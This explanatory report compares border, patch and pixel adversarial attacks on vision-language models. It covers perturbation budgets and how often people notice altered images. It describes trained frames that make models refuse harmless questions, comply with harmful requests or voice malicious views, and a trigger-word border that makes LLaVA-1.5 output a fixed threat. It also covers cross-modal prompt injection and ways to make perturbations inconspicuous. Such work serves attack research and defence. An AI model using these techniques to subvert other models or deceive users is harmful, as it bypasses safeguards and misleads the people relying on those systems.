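weight of token j = exp(sⱼ) / [ exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + … + exp(s₂₅₆) ]

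The token then adds up information from all 256 tokens in proportion to these weights. If all the scores are equal, the 60 edge tokens together supply 23% of what every token receives. Because the weights grow exponentially with the scores, if the border's colours raise the edge scores by 3, each edge token counts about 20 times as much and their combined share rises to 86%. If instead only one token's score rose by 8, that token alone would supply 92%.

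The next layer repeats the process with tokens that the edge has already altered. *Patch-Fool* (2022), which attacks transformer image classifiers, reports that tokens in later layers no longer match the squares they came from because they have absorbed information from many other tokens.

In a multimodal model, the border can also affect the answer directly, because the language model can draw on the edge tokens as it writes each word. The border could therefore change the answer even if the tokens for the middle of the image still described it correctly. Lu and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5 still gave relevant answers to ordinary questions about photographs after they added their trigger-word border, which suggests that much of that description survives.

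### What experiments have confirmed

The best evidence that an attacker can capture attention comes from classifiers. *Give Me Your Attention* (2022) analyses how a small patch can direct the attention of all tokens to one token that the attacker controls, and designs losses to produce this effect. Patches covering 0.5% of the image, about the area of one 16-by-16-pixel square, reduced a transformer classifier's accuracy on ImageNet to as low as 0%. *Patch-Fool* similarly selects the square that already contributes most to the others and perturbs it to attract more attention. These attacks optimise for attention and most border attacks do not, so they do not show whether a border works in the same way.

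Bissenali and colleagues provide more direct evidence on multimodal models. They build on earlier findings that some behaviours, such as refusing a request, correspond to a direction in a language model's internal vectors. Pushing the vectors along that direction makes the model refuse, and removing the component along it makes the model comply. Changing the vectors this way normally requires access to the running model. Bissenali and colleagues recorded the vectors that such an intervention would produce, then trained a frame to produce the same vectors through the image alone.

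On Qwen2.5-VL, the frame is 28 pixels wide on a 448-pixel image. The model makes one token from each 28-pixel square, so the frame again covers the outer 60 of 256 tokens, this time completely. A frame trained to cause refusals reduced the model's accuracy on 500 questions about photographs from 59.6% to 0.2%. The model declined to answer most of the questions, even though they were harmless and the photographs were fully visible.

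Bissenali and colleagues then tested whether the frame acted through the refusal direction. While the model read the image and wrote its reply, they held its vectors at their usual value along that direction and let everything else vary. On a larger set of 1,065 questions, accuracy recovered from 4.2% to 57.8%, close to the 65.6% that the model scored with an untrained frame. Fixing an unrelated direction raised accuracy only to 6.6%, and a larger change along a random direction raised it to 13.8%. A second frame, trained to make the model express malicious views, gave the same pattern. This is strong evidence that these frames change the model's general disposition to answer and leave its perception of the photograph largely intact. However, the frames were trained for this purpose, and a border optimised for a fixed sentence might work differently.

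The effect also depends on how the frame lines up with the token grid. Bissenali and colleagues tested a frame that made the model comply with harmful requests. When they shifted the framed image by up to two pixels without changing its colours, the frame lost nearly all its effect. On a test that rates the usefulness of replies to such requests from 0 to 1, its score fell from 0.57 to about 0.07, the score of an untrained frame. The attack evidently relies on precise control over what goes into each edge token.

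It is less clear whether a border needs to fill a whole row of tokens. Lan and colleagues trained borders that make LLaVA-1.5 disparage any landscape, and used GPT-4o to rate the answers from 1 (complimentary) to 5 (strongly critical).

| Border width | Average rating |
|---|---|
| No border | 1.10 |
| 42 pixels | 4.25 |
| 28 pixels | 3.83 |
| 18 pixels | 3.57 |
| 14 pixels | 3.45 |
| 10 pixels | 2.55 |

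The rating falls fastest when the border becomes narrower than one 14-pixel square, and Lan and colleagues conclude that the border begins to lose its influence at that point. Their evidence includes only one width below 14 pixels, and a narrower border also gives the attack fewer pixels to change. Bissenali and colleagues found that frames half a token wide kept about 80% of their effect on average over three models, although the effect fell by a third or more on two of them and rose on the other. Attacks by Gu and colleagues and by Lu and colleagues succeeded on LLaVA-1.5 with strips only 6 pixels wide. Full control of each square therefore seems to help, but an attack can succeed without it.

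No experiment described here establishes whether the mixing inside the image encoder or the language model's direct access to the edge tokens matters more in a multimodal model. One test would be to replace the edge tokens after encoding with those of the clean image. If the attack still worked, the inner tokens must have carried its effect.

### Patches, corners and scattered squares

An attacker can also confine a perturbation to regions other than a border. A patch attack changes one block of pixels, usually a square, without limiting the new colours. The corner attack of Lu and colleagues uses four square patches of width p, one in each corner of the image, with p = 32 by default. Both attacks fit the mask formulation, but the ones in the mask are in different places.

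On a 336-pixel image, a 6-pixel border has 7,920 pixels and touches 92 image tokens, but covers none of them completely. Four corner patches of width 32 have 4,096 pixels and touch only 36 tokens, 16 of which they cover completely. Lu and colleagues still found the border the most effective of the attacks they compared, which again suggests that partial control over many tokens can be enough.

Żołna and colleagues compared their frame with two earlier patch attacks on ImageNet classifiers. LaVAN used a patch covering about 2% of the image and produced its target label in 74.1% of cases. Adversarial Patch had to cover at least 10% of the image to reach 90%. The frame of width 4 reached 99.66% with less than 7% of the pixels. Żołna and colleagues warn that the methods differ too much for a fair comparison. Adversarial Patch, for example, was meant for use on physical objects, which is harder.

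*Phi* compares a border with a patch on the same models and questions. The border got a higher rating than the patch in five of six comparisons, but it was also much larger. On LLaVA-1.5 it covered 44% of the image, compared with 25% for the patch. The more reliable difference is that a border leaves the centre of the picture clear, while a patch in the upper left corner hides whatever was there.

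Lan and colleagues also varied the size of the patch. A 28-pixel patch, which covers four of LLaVA-1.5's squares, had no effect, with a rating of 1.02, while a 56-pixel patch, which covers sixteen, produced a rating of 3.90. A much smaller patch can fool a transformer classifier, so capturing attention is probably only part of the task. The attacker may need more tokens to carry the information that makes a model criticise unfamiliar landscapes in fluent sentences.

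The patch does not have to be in one piece. Lan and colleagues divided a patch 84 pixels wide into 36 squares, each 14 pixels wide, and scattered them over the image. The rating fell from 4.18 to 3.62, still slightly above the 3.45 for the 14-pixel border, which has more than twice as many pixels. They tested only one model and one subject, but the result gives no sign that the edge is a particularly powerful place for an attack.

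*Sparse-RS* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) treats patches and frames as versions of the same problem. It makes random changes within the permitted region and uses the classifier's output scores to guide the search, so an attacker does not need the classifier's gradients or weights. On 224-pixel images, it achieved very high success rates with patches of 20 by 20 pixels and frames 2 pixels wide, when any wrong label counted as a success.

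## What does a budget limit, and can ε be compared with border width?

The budget ε limits how far each colour value may move, and the border width h limits how many pixels may change. The two have no fixed conversion rate. On a 224-pixel image, a border 6 pixels wide can correspond to an ε below 1/255 or above 100/255, depending on how one measures the perturbation.

### Three measures of a perturbation

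Researchers mostly use three measures, each written with the letter ℓ:

- ℓ∞ is the largest change to any single colour value.
- ℓ0 is the number of colour values, or of whole pixels, that change at all.
- ℓ2 is the total size of the perturbation, √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δₙ²), where each δ is the change to one colour value.

In a grey image of four pixels, raising every pixel by 2 levels gives a largest change (ℓ∞) of 2, four changed pixels (ℓ0) and a total size (ℓ2) of √(4 + 4 + 4 + 4) = 4. Raising only one pixel by 4 levels gives an ℓ∞ of 4, an ℓ0 of 1 and an ℓ2 of 4. Although the two perturbations have the same ℓ2, a limit of 2 on ℓ∞ would rule out the second, and a limit of 1 on ℓ0 would rule out the first.

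Pixel attacks limit ℓ∞ but not ℓ0, and border attacks do the reverse. Żołna and colleagues sort earlier attacks the same way. Attacks that change the whole image slightly typically limit ℓ2 or ℓ∞, while attacks that cover part of it, such as patches, usually limit ℓ0.

Border width is a stricter limit than ℓ0 because it also determines which pixels may change. Under an ℓ0 limit, an attacker could change the same number of pixels anywhere in the image.

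The measured perturbation also depends on which image counts as clean. If the attacker shrinks a photograph to fit inside a frame, nearly every pixel differs from the original file before the attack begins. Bissenali and colleagues measure the perturbation from the shrunken photograph in its untrained frame, so only the frame's pixels count as changed.

Gu et al. and Lu et al. call both ε and the border width a "perturbation budget", and Lu et al. list them in one column of their results. In that column, 32 means 32 colour levels for the pixel attack and a width of 32 pixels for the corner attack. Lan et al. instead give the side length of the picture inside the border, so a larger number means a thinner border. Their "border size" of 252 on a 336-pixel image is a border 42 pixels wide.

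### One image, two budgets

The table compares the two budgets on a uniformly mid-grey image of 224 by 224 pixels, using ε = 8/255 for the pixel attack and a width of h = 6 for the border attack. A border of width h on a square image with side n contains 4h(n − h) pixels, so this one contains 4 × 6 × 218 = 5,232. The last column gives the ε at which a pixel attack would equal the border on each measure.

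| Measure | Pixel attack, ε = 8/255 | Border attack, h = 6 | ε that matches the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change (ℓ∞) | 8 levels | about 128 levels | about 128/255 |
| Pixels that may change (ℓ0) | 50,176 (100%) | 5,232 (10.4%) | none |
| Largest total size (ℓ2) | about 12 | about 63 | about 41/255 |
| Freedom of choice | about 615,000 bits | about 126,000 bits | less than 1/255 |
| Shift in the linear toy model | about 47 | about 78 | about 13/255 |

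The total size is the largest change per value times the square root of the number of values, which is 8/255 × √150,528 for the pixel attack and 0.5 × √15,696 for the border. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) uses the same conversion to pair an ℓ2 budget of 5 (4.6 before rounding) with an ℓ∞ budget of 3/255 on images of this size. The two budgets still allow different attacks. With an ℓ2 budget of 5, an attacker could change 25 colour values all the way from black to white, which no pixel attack at 3/255 could do.

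The row on freedom measures, in bits, how many different images the attacker can make. At ε = 8/255, each colour value has 17 settings, which give log₂ 17 ≈ 4.1 bits. A value in the border has 256 settings, or 8 bits, but there are only about a tenth as many such values. Letting the attacker choose which 5,232 pixels to change would add about 24,000 bits. Both budgets allow far more choices than text does, as Lu and colleagues argue in general terms. Choosing 100 text tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 gives about 1,500 bits. This measure doesn't show how useful the images are, and nearly all of them would have no particular effect on a model.

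The last row comes closest to measuring the effect on a model. It uses the linear toy model from the section on pixel attacks, in which every colour value has a weight of +0.01 or −0.01. The border changes only about a tenth of the values, but each by 16 times as much, so it shifts the score more. A pixel attack would need ε of about 13/255 to shift the score as much as this border does, and a border between 3 and 4 pixels wide would match ε = 8/255.

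These figures depend on several assumptions, including a mid-grey starting image, where every value can rise as far as it can fall. On a black image, no value can fall, so half of the changes that would help the pixel attack are impossible and its shift drops to about 24. The border attack also loses half of its helpful changes, but its remaining values can rise twice as far, so its shift stays at 78. Matching that shift with the pixel attack then takes an ε of about 27/255 instead of 13/255.

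The toy model also gives the border as much influence as the centre. If weights in the border were half as large as elsewhere, the border attack's shift would fall from 78 to 39 and the pixel attack's from 47 to 45, so the pixel attack's would be larger. Finally, a change of 128 levels is far outside the region where a deep network is roughly linear, which makes the border attack's 78 less trustworthy than the pixel attack's 47.

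The same ambiguity affects published comparisons, where budgets that roughly match by one measure can differ widely by another. Lu and colleagues use default budgets of a 6-pixel border and 32/255 for the pixel attack. On a mid-grey image 336 pixels on a side, these allow almost the same total size, 77 for the border and 73 for the pixel attack, but in the toy model the pixel attack shifts the score 3.6 times as far. Gu and colleagues test a 6-pixel border alongside pixel budgets of 8/255 and 16/255. At 8/255, the two attacks shift the toy model's score by similar amounts, 119 for the border and 106 for the pixel attack, but the border's total size is more than four times as large.

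### Six pixels on a larger picture

A border of fixed width covers a smaller share of a larger image. A border six pixels wide covers 10.4% of a 224 by 224 pixel image, 2.7% of an 896 by 896 pixel image, and 1.7% of a 1920 by 1080 pixel screenshot.

The model may not receive the screenshot at that size. If software shrinks it to 224 by 126 pixels, the border shrinks from 6 pixels wide to 0.7. Each pixel along the edge of the small copy is then an average of roughly 73 original pixels, some of them from outside the border. The attacker can set the colours of 35,856 pixels independently in the original border, but the small copy has only 696 pixels along its edge. For the model to receive a 6-pixel border, the attacker would need to cover about 51 pixels on every side of the screenshot, or 14% of its area.

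Even slight rescaling can weaken a border attack. When Żołna and colleagues scaled photographs with their trained 1-pixel frame from 226 pixels back to 224, the classifier's accuracy recovered from 11% to 56%. The frame lost less than 1% of its width, so most of the recovery must come from its colours blending with neighbouring pixels. With a 4-pixel frame, accuracy rose only from 0.1% to 1.2%. The researchers had not trained these frames to withstand rescaling.

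The meaning of ε depends less on resolution. A limit of 8 levels per value is the same for a small image as for a large one. Averaging pixels together cannot turn changes of up to 8 levels into larger ones, but it can shrink them, because neighbouring changes in opposite directions cancel. The total size of the change that a given ε allows does grow with the image. At 8/255, the largest possible ℓ2 norm of the change is 1.7 for a 32×32 photograph and 12 for a 224×224 one.

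A border width therefore means little unless the paper also gives the size of the image that the model receives. Bissenali and colleagues scale the width with the image, using 28 pixels on a 448-pixel image, 32 on 512 and 56 on 896, so the border is always one sixteenth as wide as the image and covers 23% of its area.

### Why researchers fix a budget, and why it is often 8/255 or 16/255

The budget is meant to keep the correct answer the same, so that a changed output counts as an error. Without a limit, an attacker who wanted a model to answer "cat" about a photograph of a dog could simply replace it with a photograph of a cat, and the model's answer would be correct.

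A common budget also makes results comparable. If one attack succeeds more often than another but makes larger changes, readers cannot tell from the success rates alone which search method is better. Setting the limit before computing the perturbation also prevents researchers from raising it without disclosure for images that are harder to attack.

None of this determines a particular value of ε. In 2017, Mądry and colleagues set ε to 8 for tiny colour photographs, and Dong and colleagues set it to 16 for larger ones. Later papers give various reasons for their choices, including precedent. *SORA* (2026), a paper on training classifiers to resist attacks, says that the perturbation should be imperceptible and should not accidentally change the true label. It lowers ε to 3/255 for greyscale images of tissue for these reasons, but uses 8/255 for all its other image collections because earlier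 work did.

*Optimal Transport as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2021) tests defences over a range of budgets and considers two upper limits based on what people can see. One is 16, on the grounds that larger perturbations become visible. The other is 30, beyond which a person would no longer recognise the object. The paper illustrates this with images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel photographs, so the same limits may not hold for larger photographs.

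Other researchers choose a budget at which the attack works. *The Odds are Odd* (2019), which proposes a way to detect adversarial images, uses the smallest ε at which almost every attack succeeds. This was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet, whose photographs are much larger. The toy model predicts a smaller ε for larger images because they have more colour values, and so more small changes to add up, although the two tests also used different classifiers. Lan and colleagues call 16/255 the best setting for their attack on LLaVA-1.5 because it is both effective and stealthy. Their ratings rose from 2.22 at 8/255 to 4.00 at 16/255, then increased only slowly at larger budgets.

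A high success rate is expected at a budget chosen in this way, and it is little evidence of how the attack would do under a tighter limit. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) avoids the problem by plotting success against a range of budgets, separately for ℓ∞ and ℓ2. These curves show the budget at which an attack begins to work and whether one method beats another at every budget or only at some, but they don't allow ε and h to be plotted on the same axis.

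### Budgets that vary across the image

Pixel and border attacks are two extreme cases of a more general rule, in which each pixel i has its own limit εᵢ:

|change to any colour value of pixel i| ≤ εᵢ

In a pixel attack, εᵢ is the same small number everywhere. In a border attack, εᵢ is the full colour range inside the strip and zero elsewhere. The frames of Bissenali and colleagues are an intermediate case, where εᵢ is 32/255 inside the strip and zero elsewhere. In the toy model, such a frame shifts the score about as much as a pixel attack with ε = 7.5/255, because it covers 23% of the image. Without the colour limit, a frame of that width would match a pixel attack with ε of about 30/255.

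The CrossMPI attack, described in *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), varies the limit smoothly across the image, allowing larger changes on and around the main object and smaller ones in the distant background. It is still a kind of pixel attack, since every pixel may change, but it favours the part of the picture that a border attack leaves unchanged.

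To set the limits, the attacker first asks a language model, GPT-5.4-mini, to describe the image in one sentence. A second program then scores how much each pixel contributes to the match between image and sentence. Dividing by the highest score gives each pixel an importance r between 0 and 1. The attacker also finds the centre of the most important pixels and measures each pixel's distance d from it, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Each pixel then gets a weight w and a limit:

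w = 1 + r − (1 − r) × d

εᵢ = ε × (1 − λ + λ × w / average w)

The setting λ controls how uneven the limits are, and λ = 0 gives an ordinary pixel attack. Yang and colleagues use λ = 0.3 and a base ε of 16/255. If the average weight is 1, the most important pixel has a weight of 2 and may change by up to 20.8 levels, while an unimportant pixel at the greatest distance has a weight of 0 and may change by up to 11.2 levels.

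Dividing by the average weight keeps the average limit at 16/255, but 16/255 is no longer an upper bound on ℓ∞ because some pixels may exceed it. Both papers would report 16/255, even though an ordinary pixel attack must keep every pixel's change within that limit. Raising some limits and lowering others also slightly increases the largest possible ℓ2 norm.

This redistribution would not help in the toy model, because every colour value has the same influence and the limits add up to the same total. CrossMPI can benefit from it only if a real model depends more on some regions than on others. The formula includes distance because importance scores alone can select scattered patches of background, and Yang and colleagues want the perturbation to cover the whole object.

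Their own test suggests the benefit is small. They computed perturbations on one version of the open model MiniGPT-4, where the attack succeeded every time with or without varying limits. On four other models, varying the limits with λ = 0.3 raised the success rate by 1 to 3 percentage points over a uniform budget. With λ = 0.4, the rate on one of the four fell from 88% to 83%, which is lower than with a uniform budget. Limits based on importance alone, without distance, did worse than a uniform budget on three of the four.

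Yang and colleagues also chose λ = 0.3 because it did best in this comparison, which makes the gain look larger than it would on fresh images. The number of images is uncertain too. The paper describes samples of 500, but a reported rate of 96.08% is impossible with 500 images. It would fit 98 successes out of 102, and a gain of two points would then be about two images.

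## What can people see at each budget?

A pixel attack is imperceptible only if a person looking for a difference cannot tell the adversarial image from the clean one, though papers often use the word simply because ε is small. In tests by several research teams, people spotted from 27% to more than 80% of the images perturbed at 8/255, one of the most common budgets, and missed nearly all of those perturbed at 1/255. A border of unrestricted noise is plainly visible, so the relevant test for a border attack is whether anyone would find the strip suspicious.

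### Detection rates from 1/255 to 16/255

*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) reports the largest of these studies, which also covers the smallest budgets. Redgrave and Czajka recruited 330 people online and showed each one 50 images of birds, 224 pixels on a side. The images were ten photographs, each shown clean and perturbed at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255 to fool an image classifier. For each image, participants said whether it was perturbed. They almost always missed the faintest perturbations, but found most of those at 4/255 and more than 80% at 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that images at 8/255 may be too easy to notice to count as truly successful attacks. They consider small budgets more dangerous wherever a human operator could spot a problem.

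People were worse at spotting M-Attack-V2, a pixel attack computed on open image encoders to fool closed models. In *Pushing the Frontier of Black-Box LVLM Attacks via Fine-Grained Detail Targeting*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) showed participants 25 clean and 25 perturbed images in random order and asked them to label each one as clean or perturbed. Across ten groups, participants identified an average of 42% of the perturbed images at 16/255 and 27.4% at 8/255.

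In a third study, *An h-Space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-Shot Personalization*, Xu, Kamath and colleagues (2025) perturb photographs of people so that an image generator trained on the photographs fails to learn their faces. Twenty-six volunteers compared original and perturbed face photographs side by side, with 30 pairs at each budget. They could pick either image as the perturbed one or answer that both were the same.

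| Study | Task | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redgrave and Czajka | Single images of birds | more than half | over 80% | not tested |
| Zhao and colleagues | Single images, mixed subjects | not tested | 27.4% | 42% |
| Xu and colleagues | Pairs of face photographs | 35% | 60.8% | 88.3% |

The 35% score at 4/255 does not establish whether people could see the perturbation. Xu and colleagues describe it as chance level, because a random choice among three answers is right a third of the time. But one image in every pair was perturbed, so "both the same" was never correct. People who saw no difference could score anywhere from 0%, if they always answered "both the same", to about 50%, if they always picked an image. A score of 35% could mean that people picked an image in 70% of the pairs and were right half the time, as they would be if they were guessing. It could also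 mean that they picked an image in 40% of the pairs and were right almost 90% of the time. The paper does not break down the answers, which would be needed to tell these cases apart.

Even a true chance result would not prove that people see no difference. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025) stress this point in *SCOOTER*, a method for testing whether altered images look real. They ask researchers to decide in advance how large a difference would be negligible, and then to show that the real one is smaller.

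### Why the rates differ

At 16/255, people spotted 42% of the perturbed images in one study and 88.3% in another. Much of that gap may come from the task. A person who judges a single image has nothing to compare it with and must decide how suspicious it has to look before calling it perturbed. Participants in the study by Zhao and colleagues were cautious, calling only 2% of the clean images perturbed in the 16/255 test and 6.9% in the 8/255 test. With a lower threshold, they would have caught more of the perturbed images but also mislabeled more of the clean ones.

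Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, separates this caution from the ability to see a difference. It measures the ability as:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, with 50% at zero. If people cannot tell the images apart, d′ is 0. For M-Attack-V2, d′ is −0.20 + 2.05 = 1.85 at 16/255 and −0.60 + 1.48 = 0.88 at 8/255. The theory also predicts that the same people would pick the perturbed image from a pair about 90% of the time at 16/255 and 73% at 8/255. The corresponding figures in the face study were 88.3% and 60.8%. The prediction depends on idealised assumptions, and the option of answering "both the same" probably reduced the number of correct answers in the face study. Still, the two studies agree much better on this measure than in their raw figures.

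By this measure, M-Attack-V2's perturbations are perceptible at both budgets. Zhao and colleagues emphasise that 58% of the perturbed images passed inspection at 16/255, but people flagged perturbed images 21 times as often as clean ones.

At 8/255, participants in the bird survey were better at finding perturbations than the people who judged M-Attack-V2. Differences in caution can't explain their high rate, because they almost always missed the images at 1/255 and so can't have been calling clean images perturbed very often either. They had more help, because Redgrave and Czajka first showed them labelled examples of clean and perturbed images and then showed each photograph in five versions, which they could compare from memory. The attacks and the photographs also differed, and both affect what people see.

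### Four attacks at the same ε

Zhao and colleagues also compared M-Attack-V2 with three other attacks at 16/255. Ten participants each saw 40 images, ten from each attack. The researchers told them that exactly half of the images were perturbed and asked them to pick the 20 that looked most perturbed, although all 40 were. The last column below gives the average change per colour value, converted from the perturbation sizes in the paper.

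| Attack | Images picked as perturbed | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| AnyAttack | 84% | 13.8 levels |
| SSA-CWA | 54% | 15.0 levels |
| M-Attack-V2 | 32% | 9.7 levels |
| M-Attack | 30% | 7.7 levels |

Everyone had to pick 20 images out of 40, so the four rates average 50% however visible the perturbations are, and they can't be compared with the 42% from the single-image test. Replacing AnyAttack with a subtler attack would have raised the other three rates even if their images stayed the same. The ranking is still informative, since people picked AnyAttack's images more than two and a half times as often as those of either M-Attack version.

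The size of the changes explains part of the ranking. M-Attack's average change, the smallest of the four, is less than half of what ε allows. But people picked SSA-CWA's images much less often than AnyAttack's, even though SSA-CWA makes larger changes on average. How the changes are arranged probably also matters, because stripes and repeated shapes stand out more than fine, irregular speckle. Zhao and colleagues do not analyse the patterns, but Xu and colleagues warn that some protective attacks use fixed patterns, including moiré textures (fine wavy stripes), which can leave visible traces.

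### How texture hides a perturbation

The same noise is easier to see in some photographs than in others. *IAP* (Dutta and Zhang, 2025) builds on research showing that people notice changes less in strongly textured areas than along edges. For example, if three neighbouring pixels in a clear sky have brightness values of 180, 181 and 180, a change of 8 levels is 17 times their standard deviation. If three neighbouring pixels in a patch of grass have values of 60, 120 and 85, the same change is only a third of their standard deviation.

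Dutta and Zhang turn this idea into a score for how sensitive people are to a change at each pixel:

sensitivity = 1 / (√min(σ_horizontal, σ_vertical) + λ)

Here σ is the standard deviation among neighbouring pixels in one direction, and λ is a small number that prevents division by zero. The formula uses the smaller of the two deviations so that an edge does not count as texture. At the side of a building, brightness changes sharply from left to right but barely from top to bottom, so the smaller deviation is low and the sensitivity is high. In grass, brightness varies in both directions, so the sensitivity is low.

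An ordinary pixel budget allows the same change in sky as in grass, even though speckle is easier to see in smooth areas. Faces have large areas of smooth skin, and many bird photographs have a blurred background. This could explain some of the high detection rates, but neither study tested it.

### What SSIM and LPIPS measure

Human studies take time and money, and many papers report computed scores instead. One of the most common is SSIM (structural similarity), which slides a small window over both images and compares what it finds there:

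SSIM = [ (2μ₁μ₂ + C₁) × (2σ₁₂ + C₂) ] / [ (μ₁² + μ₂² + C₁) × (σ₁² + σ₂² + C₂) ]

The μ terms are the average brightness of each window and the σ² terms are the variances. The covariance σ₁₂ measures how closely the pixel values in the two windows rise and fall together. C₁ and C₂ are small constants that keep the result stable. Identical windows score 1, and the image's score is the average over all windows.

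SSIM captures some of the effect of texture. With the usual constants, random noise of plus or minus 8 levels lowers the score to 0.95 in a grassy window with a standard deviation of 25, but to 0.49 in a window of sky with a standard deviation of 1. The score also depends on the pattern of the change. Brightening a window evenly from an average of 100 to 108 also uses the full budget of 8/255, but lowers the score only to 0.997.

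LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) feeds both images to a trained neural network and measures how much the network's internal features differ between them. It weights the features to match people's judgements of which of two distorted images looks closer to an original. A score of 0 means no difference.

*RAID* (Eddoubi, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports both scores for a large collection of images perturbed to fool detectors of AI-generated images. The table gives the averages.

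| Budget | SSIM (1 = identical) | LPIPS (0 = identical) |
|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0.85 | 0.09 |
| 16/255 | 0.63 | 0.24 |
| 32/255 | 0.47 | 0.40 |

Both scores show more distortion as the budget grows, but neither has a cut-off between visible and invisible changes. For this reason, Eddoubi and colleagues decline to call their perturbations imperceptible, even at 8/255. Fazlija and colleagues cite earlier findings that standard perceptual measures do not necessarily agree with human perception. LPIPS may also overstate the visible change, because it relies on a neural network and attackers design perturbations to disturb neural networks.

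Averaging SSIM over the whole image is especially misleading for borders. Suppose a 224-pixel image has a 6-pixel border of noise, and SSIM is 0 inside the border and 1 everywhere else. The border covers 10.4% of the image, so the average is about 0.90, or slightly lower in practice because SSIM windows next to the border overlap it. That is higher than the 0.85 for the RAID images at 8/255, even though the border is far easier to see.

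### When a small change alters what people perceive

A perturbation within 8/255 can change a person's answer, although researchers usually assume that it won't, even if the person notices some speckle. *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (Fort, 2025) gives two examples from an attack on a defended classifier that combines predictions made at several resolutions. One perturbation changed the classifier's answer for a picture of a house to "road", and another changed its answer for a picture of the sea to "mountain". When Fort showed the altered pictures to a lecture audience with a short list of possible labels, the audience mostly chose the attacker's labels too.

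This evidence is informal because Fort selected the two pictures, reports no counts, and may have steered the audience with the list. All four labels are categories in CIFAR-100, the collection of 32-by-32-pixel photographs on which Fort tested the defence. Pictures that small can be hard to recognise even when clean.

The effect is still plausible. To fool a classifier that also examines reduced copies of the image, a perturbation has to survive shrinking, so it cannot consist only of fine speckle. If the attacker raises one area by 8 levels and lowers the area next to it by 8, the contrast between them changes by 16, which might suggest a new outline in a blurry picture. Zhao and colleagues observe that their successful perturbations tend to contain clearer shapes related to the target picture. If people also see a road, the classifier's answer is arguably not an error, and the budget has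 failed to keep the correct answer the same.

Fort also found that a published budget was wrong. In 2024, Jie Zhang, Florian Tramèr and colleagues reported breaking this defence within 8/255. Their code ran for up to 20 rounds and measured each round's change from the previous round's result instead of from the clean image. The total change could therefore grow by about 8 levels per round, and it reached as much as 160/255. In one resulting image, at 83/255, the perturbation is obvious at a glance. Zhang and Tramèr acknowledged the mistake.

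### Is a border inconspicuous?

A strip of unrestricted noise would fail any of these tests of imperceptibility. On a 336-pixel image, a border 6 pixels wide takes up 1.8% of the width on each side. If the image is displayed 7 centimetres wide on a phone, each strip is about 1.25 millimetres wide, and anyone comparing it with the clean image would see it at once. At best, the border is inconspicuous, meaning visible on inspection but unlikely to arouse suspicion. A viewer might take it for a decorative frame, a compression fault or the edge of a window in a screenshot.

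Researchers test imperceptibility by telling people about the perturbation and asking them to find it. To test whether a border is inconspicuous, they would have to give people the pictures for some other purpose, such as choosing a photograph to share, and see whether anyone objects to it. None of the detection studies above used a border, and all of them warned their participants, so they probably overstate how often people would notice a pixel attack in ordinary use.

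The nearest evidence comes from Dutta and Zhang, who designed square patches that cover 14% of a 224-pixel photograph, with no fixed limit on how far a colour may change. They asked 28 people with a background in machine learning to compare clean and altered photographs side by side. Each person saw ten pairs with the new patches and ten with patches made by ordinary PGD. Participants picked out the altered photograph in 4.2% of the pairs with the new patches and 94.5% of those with PGD patches. The 4.2% rate suggests that most of them saw nothing wrong with either image. It does not mean that they did worse than guessing, because they could also answer that both images looked clean or that both looked altered.

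Dutta and Zhang kept the colour changes in the PGD patches within 16/255. People still found almost all of the patches, even though the average SSIM inside them was about 0.80. A strip of noise with no colour limit should be even easier to spot.

The new patches were hard to see because the attack searches for a position that matters to the classifier but where people are less sensitive to changes. It then makes pixels lighter or darker without altering their basic colour, and it penalises changes in smooth areas. A border attacker cannot move the strip, but could choose a photograph with grass or leaves along its edges and restrict the colour changes in the same way. The number of pixels would not be an obstacle, since the patch has 7,056 pixels and a border 8 pixels wide on the same image has 6,912. It is much less certain that such a border could make a multimodal model produce a whole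 sentence, because Dutta and Zhang attacked only classifiers, where the target was a single label such as "toaster".

An attacker could also leave the border visible and try to make it look natural. Results for other attacks without an ε limit suggest that this is hard. Fazlija and colleagues tested six attacks that recolour parts of a photograph or alter it with an image generator. Their 346 participants each rated 50 real and 50 altered images, one at a time, from −2 (definitely modified) to +2 (definitely real). An attack passed if its images scored within 0.2 points of the real ones on average, and all six failed.

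Participants in that study knew that some images were modified, and their ratings measure whether a photograph looks real. That may be the wrong standard for a frame. Viewers know that somebody added the frame, so it only has to look like one a person might have chosen. The frames of Bissenali and colleagues, whose colours stay within 32/255 of an ordinary picture frame, are more likely to look like that than a strip of coloured noise is.

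## Which attack succeeds more often at a given budget?

The border attack clearly beat the pixel attack when one perturbation had to work on any picture, but the two tied when the attacker knew the picture in advance and could prepare that one alone. Both results date from February 2024 and come from LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 model, so the success rates may not hold for current models.

### One perturbation for any picture

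The trigger-word attack of Lu and colleagues is meant to make LLaVA-1.5 reply with a fixed eight-word threat whenever a question contains the word "SUDO", whatever the picture shows. They made each perturbation using 40 or 80 training pairs of pictures and questions. They tested the attack on 200 pairs and counted a reply as a success only if it matched the threat exactly.

The test used three collections. VQAv2 has ordinary photographs with questions written by people, SVIT has photographs with reasoning questions written by GPT-4, and the third has pictures generated by DALL-E 3. For the corner attack, the table gives the width of each of the four patches.

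| Attack | VQAv2, 40 pairs | VQAv2, 80 pairs | SVIT, 40 pairs | SVIT, 80 pairs | DALL-E 3, 40 pairs | DALL-E 3, 80 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel, ε = 32/255 | 52.5% | 57.5% | 61.5% | 45.0% | 72.5% | 86.5% |
| Pixel, ε = 48/255 | 56.5% | 84.0% | 77.5% | 80.0% | 90.5% | 96.0% |
| Corners, 32 pixels | 3.0% | 50.5% | 65.0% | 88.5% | 85.0% | 85.0% |
| Corners, 48 pixels | 87.5% | 87.5% | 96.0% | 70.0% | 95.0% | 79.5% |
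| Border, 6 pixels | 89.5% | 88.5% | 95.0% | 90.0% | 95.5% | 100.0% |
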